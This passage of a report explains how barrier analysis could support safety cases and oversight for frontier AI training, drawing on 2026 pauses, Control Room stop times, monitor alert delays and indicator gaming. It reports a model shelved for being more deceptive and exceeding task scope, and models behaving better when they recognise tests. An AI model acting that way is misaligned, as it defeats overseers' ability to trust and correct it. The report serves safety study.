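OpenAI has also proposed limits on capability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers across the industry would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold, and the first would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a threshold determines when a developer needs an analysis, without setting how low the resulting risk must be.

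### How the results enter a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it doesn't aim to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. The model should instead supply part of the evidence. For the test environments, it could do so like this:

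| Claim in the safety case | Evidence from the barrier analysis | An objection to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the important ways to fail | List of initiating events, including those without a diagram | A recent incident elsewhere fits none of them |
| The safeguards work | Performance requirements, trials, planted flaws | The trials left out the newest network route |
| They rarely fail together | Shared basic events, values of β | Both engineers use one checklist |
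| Working conditions have not weakened them | Scores and the records behind them | The scores are older than the last reorganisation |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Range for the yearly frequency, compared with a limit | The limit covers only this sequence |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

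Under the OpenAI guidelines reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and each could veto the run. The outline by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also includes audits, a complete account of the remaining risk, and dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people assume the run has gone wrong and explain why. A barrier analysis would make those dissents easier to evaluate. If a dissenter thinks time pressure is worse than its letter score indicates, the analyst can change the letter and show the reviewers how much the result changes. Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

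Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central service called Control Room authorises the jobs and can stop their output. A developer with such a service could make an approval lapse when a score falls below an agreed threshold, although nobody appears to have tried this.

### Where the analysis fits in a safety framework

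OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm, and leaves the company to judge what is sufficient. A barrier analysis can inform this judgement, but it can't show that a deployment complies with a risk limit, because the framework doesn't state one.

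OpenAI's November account describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. During research, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. Later, it relies more on the model's training and on controls in the system around it. The analyst therefore needs a separate diagram for each stage, because a network barrier that protects a training run may be absent when employees give the same model internet access.

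Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for internal improvement than for external accountability. Performance requirements from a barrier diagram, such as a deadline for opening high-priority alerts, could replace some of the frameworks' vague wording.

### The pauses and staff changes of 2026

No published account appears to show that OpenAI or Anthropic used this kind of analysis for its decisions in 2026, but such an analysis could help answer questions that several of those decisions raised.

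In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

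In the running example, a two-week pause in evaluations would prevent 2/52 of a year's risk, or about 0.0035 open connections. If the engineers used the time to halve the network test's miss rate, they would prevent 0.045 open connections in the following year, about thirteen times as many. A pause reduces risk mostly through the changes made before work resumes. OpenAI examined its workloads one by one before restarting them, and a barrier analysis could have compared the workloads' remaining risks.

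**Restoring access.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring of whole task sequences, then restored limited access. An analyst would add each new failure to the diagram and check that at least one of the new safeguards could interrupt it.

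OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed the scope of a task. A model's own restraint is one of the barriers, so if it weakens, the others have to fail less often to keep the risk the same. For example, if a new model exceeded its authority three times as often, the remaining barriers together would have to fail a third as often.

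Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's report on OpenAI's proposed limits. Such a delay creates time for safety work only if the release date moves too. Otherwise, the delay may shorten the testing period by six weeks, which would worsen the time-pressure score.

**Moving staff.** Anthropic moved product engineers to security work, but the move did not cover the evaluations where its incidents occurred. Before a similar transfer, an analyst could list the basic events that the new staff would affect and identify any important event that nobody would be working on. The analyst would also need to rescore the teams that lose people.

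Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that OpenAI's head of safety left in July and that the safety department moved under a vice-president for research and safety. OpenAI's research chief argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in design and launch decisions. The merger might also make it harder for them to oppose the research managers they now report to. After such a change, an analyst should rescore supervision, communication and authority without assuming that they have improved or worsened.

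### Keeping the scores up to date

Offshore companies and AI developers both change between full analyses, so somebody has to decide in advance which changes require new scores. These triggers are suggestions:

| Change | What to redo | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or training that changes its capabilities | Initiating events and the barriers' average probabilities | Release manager |
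| New tool or network route | Diagram and fault trees | Infrastructure lead |
| Team lost, merged or moved | Staffing, supervision, competence and communication | Managers of all affected teams |
| Review backlog above an agreed size for two weeks | Workload and time pressure | Monitoring lead |
| Near miss, or a relevant incident elsewhere | Predicted frequencies and missing events | Incident lead |
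| Six months without any of these | A sample of every factor's records | Analyst |

Some of these triggers for review have a precedent. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must reconsider its safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. Staffing and workload need more frequent reviews because they can deteriorate in a week.

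Someone also needs to be responsible for each score. OpenAI wants the managers in charge of a training run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to improve working conditions, but also to grade those conditions generously. So it makes sense for the managers to supply the records, someone outside the release team to assign the grade, and the analyst to recalculate the risk.

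The offshore risk barometer, which Lee and colleagues examined, follows barrier condition between full analyses. It combines the indicator scores into a status for each barrier and then a reading for the whole risk. When the reading rises, its operators can trace it back to the indicator responsible. An AI developer could build a simple version by calculating the risk for each grade in advance. With the other scores from the bad year and with β, time pressure gives these readings:

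| Time pressure | Open connections a year | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.026 | None |
| D | 0.051 | Team lead frees time for second checks |
| E | 0.090 | Postpone evaluations that leave less than four hours |
| F | 0.15 | Stop new evaluations until the score improves |

Small monthly samples can cause false alarms. The developer runs about 17 evaluations a month, and time pressure is rated D when more than 15% of them leave too little time for the second check. If the true share stays at 10%, time pressure will still be rated D by chance in about a quarter of months. Pooling the last three months halves the false alarms, but a real deterioration takes longer to show.

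Response times also make good indicators, and a barometer should track the whole interval from the start of an incident to the stop. During OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job. With the same alert and response times, a stop that needed a human decision would take at least 18 minutes, nearly all of it before anyone used Control Room.

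A barometer cannot detect a barrier or initiating event that is missing from its diagram. A new network route may leave every reading unchanged, so the table of triggers requires a new diagram whenever a route is added.

### How indicators get gamed

When a release depends on a score, people have a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. Suppose a monitoring team has to reduce its backlog before a launch, so it raises the threshold for alerts. The backlog halves, the workload score improves from E to C, and the calculated risk falls. But the monitor now flags only 70% of planted flaws instead of 90%, so its miss rate has tripled.

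The best countermeasure is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse if someone cheats. Here the second indicator is the share of planted flaws detected, and the team shouldn't know when the flaws will arrive. Other forms of gaming call for different precautions:

- **Splitting a sequence.** An outcome expected 0.15 times a year exceeds a limit of 0.1, but two halves at 0.075 each do not. The limit should apply to the total, and the analyst should record every change to the list of sequences.
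- **Choosing a good period.** A team might score itself in a quiet month, so someone outside the team should pick the weeks.
- **Filling in records late.** Engineers may sign a month of checklists on the day before an audit. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agent transcripts, and a developer could store its checklists and their timestamps the same way.
- **Adjusting the formula.** If the panel changes the weights or limits after the scoring, it should publish the results from before and after the change.

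Test results can mislead even if every employee is honest. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. OpenAI recommends measuring how often models recognise tests and setting a limit on that rate, above which a run is blocked.

A developer that calculates its own pass mark creates a similar difficulty. OpenAI proposes to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published values for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

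Outside assessors can help if they can see the records and talk to staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two seemed free to talk to employees and none had access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

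One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that colleagues sign checklists without doing the checks, Apollo would need logs to prove it unless OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful protection.

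### Questions for an outside reviewer

1. What exactly counts as the unwanted outcome, and which ways of reaching it did the analyst leave out?
2. Does every barrier have a performance requirement and a recent test against realistic failures or attacks?
3. Where did each average probability come from, and what were the working conditions at the time?
4. Who set the weights and limits, and had they already seen the scores?
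5. Which record supports each score, and which factors should say "unknown" instead of C?
6. What single condition could defeat two barriers, and how did the analyst allow for it?
7. Does the recommended decision stay the same at both ends of every important range?
8. How many near misses did the model predict, and how many occurred?
9. What has changed since the analyst last scored the factors?
10. Who benefits from a low result, and which inputs could that person change?
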